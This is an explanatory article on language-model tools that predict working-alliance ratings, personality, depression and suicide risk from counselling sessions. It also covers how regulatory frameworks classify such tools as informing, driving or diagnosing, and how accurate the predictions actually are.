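# Language-model prediction tools in mental-health counselling: why they should inform counsellors rather than diagnose or treat, and what safeguards they need

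## What prediction tools in counselling do

Prediction tools in mental-health counselling use the text of a session, or other data about a client, to estimate things that nobody has observed directly, such as how the client rates the relationship with the counsellor, how distressed the client is, whether there is a risk of suicide, and which disorder fits. Since about 2023, researchers have increasingly built these tools on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Some of these researchers specify that counsellors may use the predictions to understand a client better, but that nobody should use them to diagnose, to treat, or to replace professional judgement.

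### Counselling and its neighbours

In counselling, a trained professional talks with people to help them with their mental health, studies, work and relationships. In March 2010, delegates to the American Counseling Association's *20/20* project agreed on a common definition of counselling as a professional relationship that empowers people to reach goals in these areas. The definition does not mention disorders. The American Counseling Association (2014) later published a much wider scope of practice, which includes psychotherapy, diagnosis, testing, crisis intervention and the treatment of mental disorders.

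Counselling overlaps with psychotherapy and psychiatry. Psychotherapy treats psychological problems by talking, usually according to a particular method. Psychiatry is the branch of medicine that deals with mental disorders, and psychiatrists can prescribe drugs. A person with panic attacks might see a counsellor, a psychotherapist or a psychiatrist.

Who may diagnose a mental disorder depends on the licence and the place. Under the Ohio Administrative Code's *Scope of Practice for Counselors*, a licensed professional counselor may diagnose only under the supervision of a more senior professional, while a licensed professional *clinical* counselor may do so alone. In New York, diagnosis is a separate permission that lasts three years at a time. Qualified mental health counselors have been able to apply for it since June 2024, according to NYSED's *Diagnostic Privilege for Certain Mental Health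 Practitioners*. According to China Briefing's *The Mental Healthcare Industry in China*, China's stricter mental health law bars psychological counsellors from diagnosing or treating mental disorders and from practising psychotherapy. Several of the tools described below come from Chinese counselling sessions.

### How a language model makes a prediction

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large amount of text, to continue any text with plausible words. It stores what it has learned in billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A developer can turn it into a prediction tool by giving it a transcript followed by a question whose answer is a number or a label, so that the natural continuation is an estimate. Developers can get good answers from it in two ways.

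One method is prompting, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged and relies on the wording of the instruction. *CARE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that predicts how clients rate the working alliance, the collaboration between client and counsellor, which consists of agreed goals, agreed tasks and a personal bond. The model receives the text of the session, an instruction to answer as if it were the client, and an item from a standard alliance questionnaire, such as whether the things done in therapy will help the client to change. It then gives a rating from 1 ("seldom") to 5 ("always") with supporting quotations.

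The wording of the prompt makes a large difference to a model's accuracy. In *Predicting the Big Five Personality Traits in Chinese Counselling Dialogues*, Yan, Ma and colleagues (2024) used Qwen1.5-110B, a large general-purpose model, to estimate clients' open-mindedness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and negative emotionality. When they asked for the traits directly, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.17 with the clients' own questionnaire answers (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one). The correlation was 0.05 when they told the model to play the client, 0.32 when they had it fill in the 60-item personality questionnaire, and 0.43 when they did both.

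The other way is fine-tuning, which changes the model's parameters. The developer collects sessions for which the right answer is known, such as the client's own rating, and trains the model further to bring its output closer to those answers. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Pattern Recognizers to Personalized Companions*, distinguish full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter, from methods that need less computation because they freeze most parameters and train a small added part. They also warn that fine-tuning can amplify biases in the data and make a model worse on cases unlike its training examples.

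Fine-tuning can still improve predictions considerably. Yan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of answers, one close to the client's own and one far from it. Its average correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.58, well above that of the much larger Qwen model. This result needs some caution because they describe dividing their data into training and test sets by session. A client's personality score is the same in every session, so if one client's sessions were in both sets, the model could have done better by recognising the client. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in 2026 by keeping all of a client's sessions in the same set when they fine-tuned their alliance predictor.

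### From the session to the counsellor's screen

A spoken session goes through several steps before a counsellor sees a number, and each step can introduce errors. *Development and validation of large language model rating scales* (Eberhardt, Vehlen and colleagues, 2025) documents the first steps in unusual detail. The study used 1,131 recorded sessions from a university outpatient clinic in Germany to measure how engaged patients were in their therapy.

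The clinic first recorded each session through a single microphone. Assistants then checked the sound and kept only recordings with exactly two speakers. Mumbled answers and shrugs are lost at this point, because only the words go on to the next step. Counselling by text chat needs no recording or transcription, because the chat log is already a transcript.

Next, speech-recognition software turns the sound into text. The usual measure of its mistakes is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words as a share of all words. Eberhardt and colleagues compared software transcripts of 342 sessions with human ones and found a mean rate of about 27%. *An Automated Quality Evaluation Framework of Psychotherapy Conversations with Local Quality Estimates* (2021) describes an older system for therapy sessions with a rate of 46%, while *AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews*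 reports 9.4% for a handful of interviews. The recordings differ too much for these figures to show a trend, and a transcript with a low error rate can still contain a serious mistake. In one of the psychiatric interviews, a patient correctly spelled "radio" backwards as a test of concentration, but the transcript contained only three of the five letters, which made a healthy answer look like a sign of impairment. The software can also produce phrases that nobody spoke, which *Predicting Psychological Well-Being from Spontaneous Speech using LLMs* (2026) avoids by using only human transcripts.

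Eberhardt and colleagues argue that their transcripts preserved the substance of what was said despite a 27% error rate, since matching sentences from the two kinds of transcript scored 0.90 for similarity of meaning on a scale up to 1. That is reassuring about the average sentence, but an individual sentence could still lose a "not" and have its meaning reversed.

How much such errors matter depends on the model that reads the transcript. In *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?*, Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues (2026) had three small models estimate anxiety and depression scores from short recordings of 111 people, running each model three times on the same text. Two gave stable scores whatever the transcript, but the agreement between repeated depression scores from the third, Llama-3.1-8B, fell from 0.82 on human transcripts to 0.38 on automatic ones with a 10% error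 rate. Another model, Phi-4, estimated anxiety slightly more accurately from the worst transcripts, because the transcription software had dropped many of the "erm"s that the model wrongly counted as signs of anxiety. Eberhardt and colleagues also used Llama-3.1-8B, running it on their own computer so that no patient data left the clinic, and the alliance predictor is a fine-tuned version of it, though it works on chat logs rather than transcribed speech.

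When one microphone records two people, software must also work out who said what. If it attributes a sentence to the wrong speaker, a therapist's question about hopelessness can be recorded as the patient's statement. Transcripts are then split into pieces short enough for the model. In the German study, 1,131 sessions produced 4,574 pieces. The model scores each piece separately, so a complaint can be scored apart from its retraction in the next piece.

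When a tool produces a score, its typical error is to take words at face value. In one chat session that Li and colleagues examined, the client arrived ten minutes late after falling asleep and left early. The client rated the bond with the counsellor 1.25 out of 5. The alliance predictor gave it 4.25 and listed the client's polite "sorry" and "thanks" as evidence.

Many tools add a written explanation, which may have little to do with how the model produced the score. Loweimi and colleagues asked their models for the words in the transcript that supported each score. For two models, 93% to 95% of the cited words appeared in the transcript. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figure was 77% to 81%, and the rest were often clinical labels, such as "social withdrawal", that the speaker had never used. Even models whose scores agreed closely cited largely different words. A counsellor who treats one model's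 list as *the* reason for a score is therefore trusting it too much.

Finally, even a correct number on the screen can mislead. Clients in the data behind the alliance predictor rated the bond at 4.07 out of 5 on average. A predicted 3.7 is therefore below average, but it looks good to anyone who doesn't know the average.

### What the tools predict

The tools fall into five groups according to what they estimate.

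- The working alliance: the predictor of Li and colleagues estimates a client's ratings of goals, tasks and bond from the text of a session.
- Personality: Yan and colleagues estimate the Big Five traits from 853 counselling sessions.
- Dropout or poor outcome: Hallmen, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Fusion with Pre-trained Models for Psychotherapy Outcome Prediction from Emotional Dynamics*, estimate patients' scores for distress, well-being and mood from the faces, voices and words in 106 therapy sessions.
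- Suicide risk: in a study from 2024 that Lokadjaja, Kho and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Mental Health*, include in their review, Lee and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict suicidal thoughts from text that came directly from individuals.
- Diagnosis: in another study in that review, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested general and fine-tuned models on clinical data for obsessive-compulsive disorder and trauma.

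The groups differ in what counts as a right answer. For the alliance and for personality, the right answer is the client's own questionnaire response, so a tool can at best reproduce the client's view. The "outcome" that Hallmen and colleagues predict is also a questionnaire score, for the same session the tool analyses. Their tool does not forecast who will leave therapy early or fail to recover, which would need data on what happened to patients afterwards. It uses existing models to turn face, voice and text into numbers and a simpler statistical method to make the prediction, so it is not a language model in the narrow sense.

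Suicide-risk and diagnostic tools often give a yes-or-no result, and judging them requires three terms. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a tool flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the tool does not flag. The base rate is the share of people in the group who have the condition or will have the outcome.

The alliance researchers exclude diagnosis, but it gets a great deal of attention elsewhere. Of the 41 studies that Lokadjaja and colleagues reviewed, 31 dealt with diagnosis and only 7 with support for clinicians' decisions. Only 13 of the 41 checked a model against clinicians' assessments of real patients; most relied on exam questions, invented case descriptions or social media posts. The share of papers on each topic depends on which papers a review includes. Lokadjaja and colleagues included only peer-reviewed papers from highly ranked journals.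 Hu and colleagues, who also counted preprints and chatbots that offer therapy, found more papers on psychotherapy than on diagnosis.

### The restriction and where it comes from

Li and colleagues state the restriction most clearly in the ethics section of their paper on the alliance predictor. They recommend that counsellors use the predictions as "an additional tool" for understanding their clients better. They rule out using them for clinical diagnosis, for therapeutic intervention or in place of professional clinical judgement, because of the limitations of current language models. They give a milder version earlier in the paper, mainly describing the tool's output as free of diagnostic claims and treatment recommendations rather than setting a rule for its users.

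This position predates the tool and appears in 2024 work by overlapping groups of researchers. In *Understanding the Therapeutic Relationship between Counselors and Clients in Online Text-based Counseling*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2024) prompted general models such as GPT-4 to rate the alliance and gave two counsellors the explanations as feedback. They called this feedback an auxiliary tool that should not replace expert evaluation. Yan and colleagues (2024) wrote that personality predictions should complement professional judgement, not replace it. The 2026 paper goes further and explicitly excludes diagnosis and intervention.

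In 2024 Li and colleagues also gave three fuller reasons for limiting the models' role. First, models do not match expert assessments perfectly, and relying on a wrong result could harm the counselling and create medical and legal risks. Second, their workings are opaque, so their explanations call for caution. Third, counsellors and the public may not accept them. The first reason weakens as models improve, and the models of 2024 are far behind those of late 2026. The other two do not depend on accuracy in the same way.

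The next step planned in both alliance papers is real-time evaluation and feedback during actual counselling. A counsellor who changes course halfway through a session because a score has dropped still makes the decision. But the prediction has changed what the client receives, and it is no longer obvious whether it counts as an intervention.

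## The difference between informing, diagnosing and treating

A live score that makes a counsellor change approach falls somewhere between informing and treating. Medical-device regulators call this middle category "driving" clinical management. The restriction that Li and colleagues place on their alliance predictor has no such category, although many of the hardest cases belong in it.

### How regulators divide up medical software

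The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) is a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. Its *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) proposes a scheme for software that has a medical purpose of its own, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating a disease, and is not part of a physical device. The scheme sorts software by the role its information plays in a patient's care.

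- Software *informs* clinical management if its information will not trigger an immediate or near-term action. It might list treatment options or bring together facts about a patient. One example is a program that stores past blood-pressure readings for a clinician to review later.
- Software *drives* clinical management if its information guides the next test or the next treatment. This covers helping a clinician to reach a diagnosis, predicting a person's risk of a disease, spotting early signs, and triage, which means deciding who needs attention first.
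- Software *treats or diagnoses* if someone will use its information to act at once or soon, either by providing therapy or by establishing that a disease is present. IMDRF includes screening and detection here, so the category is wider than diagnosis in the everyday sense of naming a patient's disorder.

Two of IMDRF's examples show the difference between diagnosing and driving clinical management. Software that identifies a skin lesion as malignant or benign is diagnosing, while software that photographs the lesion and tracks its growth, to supplement the other information a clinician uses, is only driving. Surgery might follow in either case, but the first program gives the clinician an answer and the second supplies one piece of evidence towards it. The distinction is not always this clear, because "screening" for a disease counts as diagnosing while "identifying early signs" of it counts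 as driving, and a single program could fit both descriptions.

IMDRF then considers how serious the condition is. A situation is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to prevent death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health, or if the patients are especially fragile. It is serious if a correct diagnosis matters a great deal but there is normally time to notice a mistake. It is non-serious if the condition changes slowly and predictably and needs only minor treatment. Combining the two factors gives four categories, from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest).

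| Situation | Treat or diagnose | Drive | Inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

The category of a piece of software can depend as much on the condition as on what the software does. Software that predicts the risk of colorectal cancer in a high-risk group is in category III. Software that predicts the risk of stroke or heart disease is in category II, and software that predicts the risk of migraine in healthy people is in category I.

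None of IMDRF's examples concerns a mental disorder, so applying the scheme to counselling takes some interpretation. Suicide risk is clearly critical, while depression could belong in any row, depending on its severity. Restricting a tool to informing counsellors lowers its category, but not always to the lowest. A tool that informs a counsellor about a suicidal client is in category II, the same category as a tool that diagnoses a minor condition.

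### How psychotherapy researchers divide up automation

Imel, Creed and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Automation in Psychotherapy*, start from a different question, namely which part of the work a machine takes over. They distinguish four categories:

- A, scripted systems: people write all the material in advance, and the software chooses which piece to show the client, for example by following a decision tree.
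- B, AI that evaluates therapists: the software rates or summarises sessions, and people use the results for feedback, training or quality control.
- C, AI that assists therapists: the software suggests what to ask, say or try, and a human therapist provides the care.
- D, AI that provides therapy: the software writes its own replies to the client, possibly under human supervision.

In the University of Utah's *How far can automation and AI support psychotherapy?*, co-author Vivek Srikumar, a computer scientist, compares these categories to the many steps between driver assistance and a self-driving car. He asks why anyone would use the riskiest version when lighter ones, such as note-taking software, already help clinicians. Lead author Zac Imel thinks language models can support therapists in evaluation and training without coming close to replacing them. Imel also co-founded Lyssn, which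 develops AI quality-improvement programs for behavioural health services, so he has a commercial interest in category B.

The two schemes can rank the same software in opposite ways. Suppose a scripted chatbot gives prewritten exercises to people with serious depression, with no professional involved. Imel and colleagues would put it in category A, the least automated. IMDRF would put it in category IV, because it treats a serious condition and IMDRF regards a serious situation as critical when lay people use the software without specialist support. A chatbot that composes its own advice on mild trouble sleeping would be in Imel's category D but only in IMDRF's category II. Risk does not determine a tool's category in Imel's scheme, although *The Therabot Is In*, a teaching column from the Association for Psychological Science, lists clinical risk among the factors that should shape decisions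 about each category.

APS and IMDRF also treat timing differently. APS category B includes both feedback that lets the therapist adjust during a session and summaries for later use. IMDRF would separate these, classing a rating that a supervisor discusses with the counsellor next month as "informing" and a live rating that changes the next ten minutes of the session as "driving".

Third, the two schemes differ in whom the tool is about. Imel's categories B and C describe what software does for or to the therapist. A program that estimates how depressed a client is does not evaluate the therapist or suggest a reply, so it does not clearly fit any of Imel's four categories, though it fits easily into IMDRF's scheme. A tool that only grades trainees' counselling skills belongs in Imel's category B, but it may have no medical purpose and so fall outside IMDRF's scheme.

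### Three tests for an output

IMDRF's 2014 categories depend on what the maker intends, and Imel's depend on the division of labour, so neither scheme is enough to decide whether a particular output only informs the counsellor. Three further tests are based on the output itself and the situation in which a counsellor receives it.

The content test classifies an output by what it means to the person reading it. IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), a supplement to the 2014 scheme, separates clinical interpretations and interventions from workflow recommendations, such as which further test to run, and from data, such as the measured volume of an organ. Clinical interpretations include probabilities, predictions and estimates of severity as well as named diagnoses. An output can therefore interpret the client's condition without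 naming a disorder.

The default test asks what happens if nobody intervenes. The 2025 supplement describes four degrees of autonomy:

- Non-autonomous software gives the user something to consider while making a decision.
- Supervised software affects care without anyone's approval, although a user is watching and can stop it.
- Conditionally autonomous software acts alone in some cases only. For example, it might filter out normal findings and send abnormal ones to a clinician.
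- Autonomous software affects care without any user intervention.

Only non-autonomous software passes the default test, because the client's care stays as it was until a counsellor decides to change it.

The checking test is whether the counsellor can compare the output with something other than the tool. IMDRF's 2014 document lists the user's ability to detect a wrong output among the things that affect patient safety, but gives it no separate place in the grid. The 2025 supplement adds the practical question of whether the user has enough time to review the basis for the output. A counsellor could check the output against their memory of the session, the transcript, a questionnaire, or the client's answer to a direct question. The tool's own explanation isn't an independent check, because models sometimes cite words the speaker never used, as Loweimi and colleagues found. A counsellor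 with no independent check can only accept or ignore the output, and accepting it means letting the tool make the judgement.

An output must pass all three tests to count as merely informing. The tests are easy to apply to a stored blood-pressure reading but much harder for the following five outputs. The table gives the closest fit for each output in the two existing schemes.

| Output | IMDRF role | Imel category |
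|---|---|---|
| Predicted bond rating of 2 out of 5 | Inform, or drive if it guides the next session | B |
| Predicted depression-questionnaire score | Drive, or diagnose if the service uses it to screen | No clear fit |
| Risk flag that reorders a waiting list | Drive | No clear fit |
| Suggested reply that the counsellor sends with one click | Drive | C |
| Session summary that omits a disclosure | Inform | B |

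### A predicted bond rating of 2 out of 5

This output comes closest to pure information. It implies nothing about any disorder, and if the counsellor ignores it, nothing happens.

The counsellor also has good ways to check a prediction. In one session that Li and colleagues examined, the client began by acknowledging that earlier counselling had helped, but later gave minimal answers and stopped engaging with the activities. The alliance predictor gave too much weight to the early praise. A counsellor could notice the change from memory or by rereading the chat. A low prediction is harder to dismiss from memory alone, because clients do not always tell a counsellor that they are unhappy. In that case the counsellor can ask the client, or send the 12-item alliance questionnaire whose answers the tool predicts.

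The rating does more than inform once a service attaches a rule to it. If the service automatically moves every client with a predicted bond below 2.5 to another counsellor, the output fails the default test, even though the number and the software are the same.

### A predicted depression-questionnaire score

Depression questionnaires ask people how often they have had symptoms such as low mood or poor sleep, and add up the answers. On the widely used PHQ-9, scores run from 0 to 27, and clinicians commonly take 10 or more as a reason to look further. A predicted score estimates how the client would have answered, and the client may not have filled in the questionnaire at all.

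The content test gives a different result for a predicted depression score than for the bond rating. A predicted score of 17 estimates severity, which the 2025 supplement classes as a clinical interpretation, so the counsellor receives more than raw material. The score is still not a diagnosis, because a clinician has to consider other explanations, how long the symptoms have lasted and how they affect the person's life.

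A counsellor can easily check a prediction by giving the client the real questionnaire. If the prediction prompts the counsellor to offer the questionnaire to someone who would otherwise not have received it, it adds information and leads to its own check. But a service that uses the prediction to save clients from filling in forms removes the best available check. IMDRF draws attention to this difference in use in the 2025 supplement by asking whether an output supplements the information behind a clinical interpretation or replaces it.

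### A risk flag that reorders a waiting list

Suppose software estimates the suicide risk of each person who writes to a counselling service for help, and moves those with high scores to the top of the list. Staff work from the top, and may not see the scores or anything that looks like a diagnosis.

Triage counts as driving clinical management in IMDRF's scheme, and suicide risk is critical, so this tool would be in category III. The default test shows, as the category does not, that the software has already acted by the time a counsellor looks at the list. If the service has five appointments a day, the person who was fifth in line loses today's appointment as soon as the software moves someone else ahead of them. Moving some people up the list delays others, and no professional has decided that those others can wait. Because the tool affects care without a user's intervention, it is autonomous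 in the sense of the 2025 supplement.

The checking test gives different results for false alarms and missed cases. Staff will notice many false alarms because they soon read what the people at the top of the list wrote. Nobody has a reason to look at the people further down, so someone at high risk whom the software missed may stay there unnoticed.

The software can instead leave the list in order of arrival and mark some names, so that a member of staff has to read the message and decide whether to move the person up. The prediction still affects care, but if staff change nothing, people are seen in the order the service would have used anyway. Cases can still be missed, because people without a mark may get less attention.

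### A suggested reply sent with one click

*CARE: Counselor-Aligned Response Engine for Online Mental-Health Support* (Astrin and colleagues, 2026) describes a real system that suggests replies. This response engine is unrelated to the alliance predictor, which is also called CARE. Astrin and colleagues built it for Sahar, an Israeli chat line for people in distress. Sahar receives more than 50,000 chats a year in Hebrew and Arabic, and its trained volunteers often answer several at once. The engine reads the whole conversation so far and drafts the volunteer's next message.

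To build it, Astrin and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B, an openly available model, separately for each language, using 800 past chats per language that the volunteers themselves had rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for effectiveness. They then had the engine draft replies at about 3,000 points in 200 other chats per language and compared the drafts with the volunteers' own replies. One measure was whether the draft used the same strategy as the volunteer: reflecting the person's feelings, prompting them to say more, suggesting a next step, or giving a neutral reply. The strategies matched for 53% of the Hebrew drafts and 74% of the Arabic ones, well above the rates for the unadapted models. These figures are approximate because an automatic classifier assigned the strategies, and a different strategy is not necessarily a worse one. Still, a Hebrew-speaking volunteer who sent every draft unchanged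 would use a different strategy from the original volunteer almost half the time. All these comparisons used past chats, so they did not test what volunteers would do with the drafts in a live conversation.

Astrin and colleagues describe the engine as decision support and leave responsibility for the final message with the counsellor. They also instruct the model not to give diagnoses or recommend medical treatment. But on a crisis line, the messages themselves are the intervention. Sending a draft such as "I hear how helpless you feel" is part of helping the person, so the content test classes it as treatment even though it contains no diagnosis or treatment recommendation.

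The engine does better on the default test, because nothing reaches the person in distress until a volunteer sends it. That step is also the only difference between Imel's category C and category D. The model's instructions are written as though it were speaking directly to the help-seeker, as an "emotional support assistant", so removing the volunteer's approval would turn the engine into a chatbot without changing the text it produces. How much the approval protects the help-seeker depends on whether the volunteer reads the draft and thinks about it. The conversation gives the volunteer an excellent independent way to check the draft, but the volunteer may have little time to use it.

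Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling*, studied a similar tool, a "copilot" on a WhatsApp crisis line in India. Counsellors could request a draft at any point and then send it as written, edit it or discard it. Over seven months, 108 counsellors sent 94,209 messages while using the copilot, and 27,778 of these were drafts they had substantially edited. They removed a question in 55% of the edited messages and an expression of empathy in 33%, and made the wording more specific in 17%. Some counsellors took out early questions to let the client set the pace. These edits are clinical choices, and they show counsellors using the draft as a starting point for their own reply.

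The remaining 70.5% of messages include both those where counsellors rejected the draft and those where they sent it with little or no change. Pham and colleagues do not report the size of each group, so the share of messages that the copilot effectively wrote is unknown. Even that share would not show how many of the unchanged drafts counsellors had read carefully and agreed with.

### A session summary that omits a disclosure

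A client might talk for most of an hour about a conflict at work and mention once, in passing, that she has been saving up her tablets. The software's summary could describe the conflict accurately and leave out the tablets.

Under IMDRF's scheme, bringing together relevant facts counts as informing, and a summary passes the content test as long as it sticks to what the client reported. The test cannot detect the problem here, which is an omission. The default test offers little reassurance either, because nothing happens if nobody intervenes, and inaction is the danger for this client. IMDRF's 2025 supplement allows for this kind of failure by counting absent data, as well as incorrect data, as a possible cause of harm.

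Whether the omission matters depends mostly on who reads the summary. The counsellor who held the session may remember the tablets, especially on the same day. A colleague who takes over the client next month has only the summary, unless the service has kept the transcript and the colleague has time to read it. That colleague relies on the software's selection of what was important in the session. This case shows why IMDRF treats otherwise identical products as distinct devices when their intended contexts of use differ.

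A summary can also act as triage, because its wording can affect which email a counsellor opens first even if the software assigns no priorities. Steigerwald and Albrecht (2026), in *From "Help" to Helpful*, had eleven models write subject lines of up to six words for emails to a German counselling service, because clients often write only "Help" or "Problem". Experienced counsellors composed the 23 email threads for the study. For an email from a parent about a child's self-harm, "Daughter hurts herself, worry and helplessness" is an example of a good subject line and "Problem with Child" of a poor one. A counsellor with a full inbox who opens the most urgent-looking emails first would probably read the email later if it had the second subject line.

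### Why intended use and actual use come apart

IMDRF defines intended use as the maker's objective intent, as reflected in the specifications, instructions and other information the maker provides. How people actually use a tool can differ from that intent.

The same output can be used for a purpose its makers did not intend. In the paper that recommends the alliance predictor as an aid for counsellors, Li and colleagues also apply it to 2,236 sessions and compare the three counsellors with the most sessions. "Counselor B" scores below average on goals, tasks and bond, and the model's explanations for this counsellor's low-scoring sessions cite vague suggestions, mechanical responses and too many "mm-hmm"s. The researchers wanted to show how feedback could help counsellors improve, and they did not name anyone. But a manager could use the same software, unaltered, to produce the same ranking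 for a pay review. That use would fit Imel's category B, which includes quality control, but it is different from helping a counsellor understand a client.

Working habits also change. IMDRF's 2014 document warns that as people get used to software, they can come to rely on it too much. It also warns that they find ways around safety features and may configure a product in ways its maker did not foresee. A volunteer who rewrites every draft when handling one chat may send drafts unedited when handling three. This can happen even when the volunteer understands the instructions, though experiments are needed to measure how often professionals follow wrong suggestions.

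Sometimes the maker changes a tool's intended use. MobiHealthNews' *FDA floats new draft guidance, created by international group* describes a draft under which a company could first sell software to inform clinicians, gather evidence while they use it, and later use that evidence to support a claim that the software drives care or diagnoses. A clinic that starts to treat a predicted depression score as a diagnosis makes the same change without declaring it or having evidence to support it.

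A disclaimer has some value because counsellors can learn from it what the tool is and isn't designed for, and because it limits what the maker can consistently advertise. It can also affect the tool's category, since IMDRF's categories depend on the maker's description, and laws that use similar categories may attach duties to that description. But the definition of intended use covers specifications as well as statements, so a company would struggle to argue that its software only informs if the software reorders a waiting list by itself.

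A disclaimer cannot change the result of the three tests. If a screen shows "probable major depression, 87%" above the words "not a diagnosis", the counsellor has still read a diagnosis with a probability attached. The disclaimer also does not restore the original order of a waiting list or give a colleague access to a transcript that the service has deleted.

The Indian crisis line already presented the copilot as support for counsellors, not a replacement, as a disclaimer is meant to do, and left counsellors in control of every message. Pham and colleagues nevertheless conclude that asking counsellors to approve or edit complete drafts may favour efficiency over their engagement with the client. They suggest changing the software, such as by offering a single empathic phrase or a safety flag instead of a full reply, limiting the number of drafts per conversation, or making the copilot available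 only in certain phases of a chat.

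## How well a model can read the counselling relationship from a transcript

A predicted alliance rating can help a counsellor understand a client only if it is close to the rating the client would have given. The most detailed evidence comes from Li and colleagues' test of their own alliance predictor. The predictor ranked sessions better than the counsellors' own ratings did. But for two of the three parts of the alliance, its scores were only slightly closer to the clients' ratings than the average rating would have been.

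### How Li and colleagues built and tested the alliance predictor

Li and colleagues used 793 sessions from a Chinese online platform, where professional counsellors talked with 82 clients by text chat for 50 minutes at a time. After each session, the client filled in the short Working Alliance Inventory, which has four items each on goals, tasks and bond. The score for each part is the average of its four items, on a scale from 1 to 5. The counsellors filled in their own version after about 730 of the sessions.

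The clients gave ratings but no reasons, so Li and colleagues used GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, to draft an explanation for each rating from the session transcript, the questionnaire item and the client's actual rating. One of two licensed counselling experts then corrected the draft. This produced 9,516 explanations, one for each of twelve items in each of 793 sessions. For example, the explanation for one low rating was that the counsellor had mainly helped the client to talk without suggesting anything practical, and that the client had called the session a waste of money.

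Li and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to produce both the rating and the explanation from the transcript and the item alone. They divided the clients into five groups of 15 to 18 and tested the model on each group after training it only on the other four, so no client was in both the training and test data.

The test makes the tool look somewhat better than it is. Training produces a series of versions of a model, and for each test group Li and colleagues kept the version with the highest correlation on that same group. Using a separate set of clients to choose the version would have avoided this. It is hard to say how much this inflated the results.

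### Correlation and error

Li and colleagues report two main measures, and they give quite different impressions of the tool.

Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It doesn't depend on their overall level, so a tool that always predicted one point too low would have a perfect correlation of 1. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in clients' ratings that the predictions can account for.

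Mean squared error is the average, over all sessions, of the squared difference between the prediction and the client's rating. A lower value means the predictions are closer to the ratings. Because the differences are squared, one error of three points counts as much as nine errors of one point.

An error of 1.00 is hard to interpret on its own, but it can be compared with the error of a baseline that ignores the transcript and predicts the average rating for every session. The baseline's mean squared error is the variance of the ratings, or their standard deviation squared. Li and colleagues do not make this comparison, but they report standard deviations of 1.02 for goals, 1.06 for tasks and 0.93 for bond. The last row of the table shows the squares of these values.

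| | Goal | Task | Bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with clients' ratings: counsellors | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Correlation with clients' ratings: tool | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Variation accounted for: counsellors | 9% | 9% | 5% |
| Variation accounted for: tool | 27% | 25% | 21% |
| Mean squared error: counsellors | 1.36 | 1.61 | 1.24 |
| Mean squared error: tool | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.70 |
| Mean squared error: always guessing the average | about 1.04 | about 1.12 | about 0.86 |

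The tool's ratings correlate much more strongly with the clients' ratings than the counsellors' ratings do. Compared with guessing the same score every time, the tool reduces error by only about 4% for goals and 6% for tasks, but by 19% for bond. The counsellors' error is 31% to 44% higher than that of the constant guess.

These comparisons are approximate because the published figures are rounded, the counsellors did not rate every session, and the five groups of clients differ. The average goal rating ranges from 3.69 in one group to 4.15 in another, and nobody would know the average of a new group in advance. If the constant guess for each group is the average of the other four, its errors rise to about 1.07, 1.16 and 0.90. The tool's advantage then grows to roughly 7%, 9% and 22%, which is still small for goals and tasks.

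The square root of the mean squared error, a rough measure of the typical error, is about one point for goals and tasks and about 0.8 for bond. The highest and lowest possible ratings are only four points apart.

### Why a tool can rank well and score badly

It may seem odd that the tool accounts for 27% of the variation in goal ratings but reduces the error by only 4%. The explanation is that correlation gives a tool credit for information that is in its predictions but on the wrong scale. If someone shifted and stretched the predictions to fit the clients' ratings as well as possible, the remaining error would be

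(1 − correlation²) × variance.

For goals, the best possible error is about 0.76 and the actual error is 1.00. For tasks, the figures are 0.84 and 1.05. So the goal and task scores are badly scaled, meaning they are too high or too low overall, or too spread out. For bond, the best possible error is 0.68 and the actual error is 0.70, so the scale is already about right.

The problem is clearer in general models without special training. GPT-4o's predictions correlated better with clients' goal ratings than those of the smaller GPT-4o-mini (0.43 against 0.35), but their error was larger (2.03 against 1.27) and almost twice that of the constant guess. GPT-4o would therefore be more useful to a counsellor deciding which of 50 sessions to review first, but its prediction for a single client would badly mislead the counsellor about how that client felt.

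Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, studied this on a larger scale by combining 11 openly available models with different instructions and answer formats to make 880 automatic raters, all applied to the same 189 interviews. In their typical set-ups, two of the models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, were almost equally good at ranking people by their depression, but Qwen put 24 of every 100 people above the cut-off for possible depression and Mistral put 80. By the participants' own answers, 30 of every 100 were above it. Lin compares such a rater to a bathroom scale whose zero is in the wrong place.

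This kind of fault can be partly corrected. Lin used 40 people with known questionnaire scores to reset each rater's cut-off, and average accuracy rose from 61% to 75%. A counselling service could do something similar by asking some of its clients to fill in the alliance questionnaire and adjusting the tool's scores to match. But it would have to recheck the adjustment whenever conditions changed. When Lin subtracted the average over-rating in the first set of interviews from the ratings in a second, related set, the typical rater went from flagging too many people to flagging too few. Even after a successful reset, two raters still disagreed on one person in five, because they ranked people differently.

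The tool ranks sessions better than the counsellors do over many comparisons, but it will often be wrong about a single pair. If the scores followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.52 would mean that, given two of the Chinese sessions at random, the tool picks the one with the higher client goal rating about 67% of the time. The counsellors' ratings would be right 60% of the time and a coin toss 50%. These percentages are only a guide, because clients' ratings bunch towards the top of the scale.

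### Whether the comparison with counsellors is fair

The counsellors in this study filled in the counsellor's version of the questionnaire, which has almost the same wording but asks for the counsellor's own view of the relationship. Their error of 1.61 for tasks therefore measures how much counsellors and clients disagreed about their work together, not how well the counsellors could have predicted their clients' answers, which nobody asked them to do. The tool, by contrast, was trained on the clients' answers.

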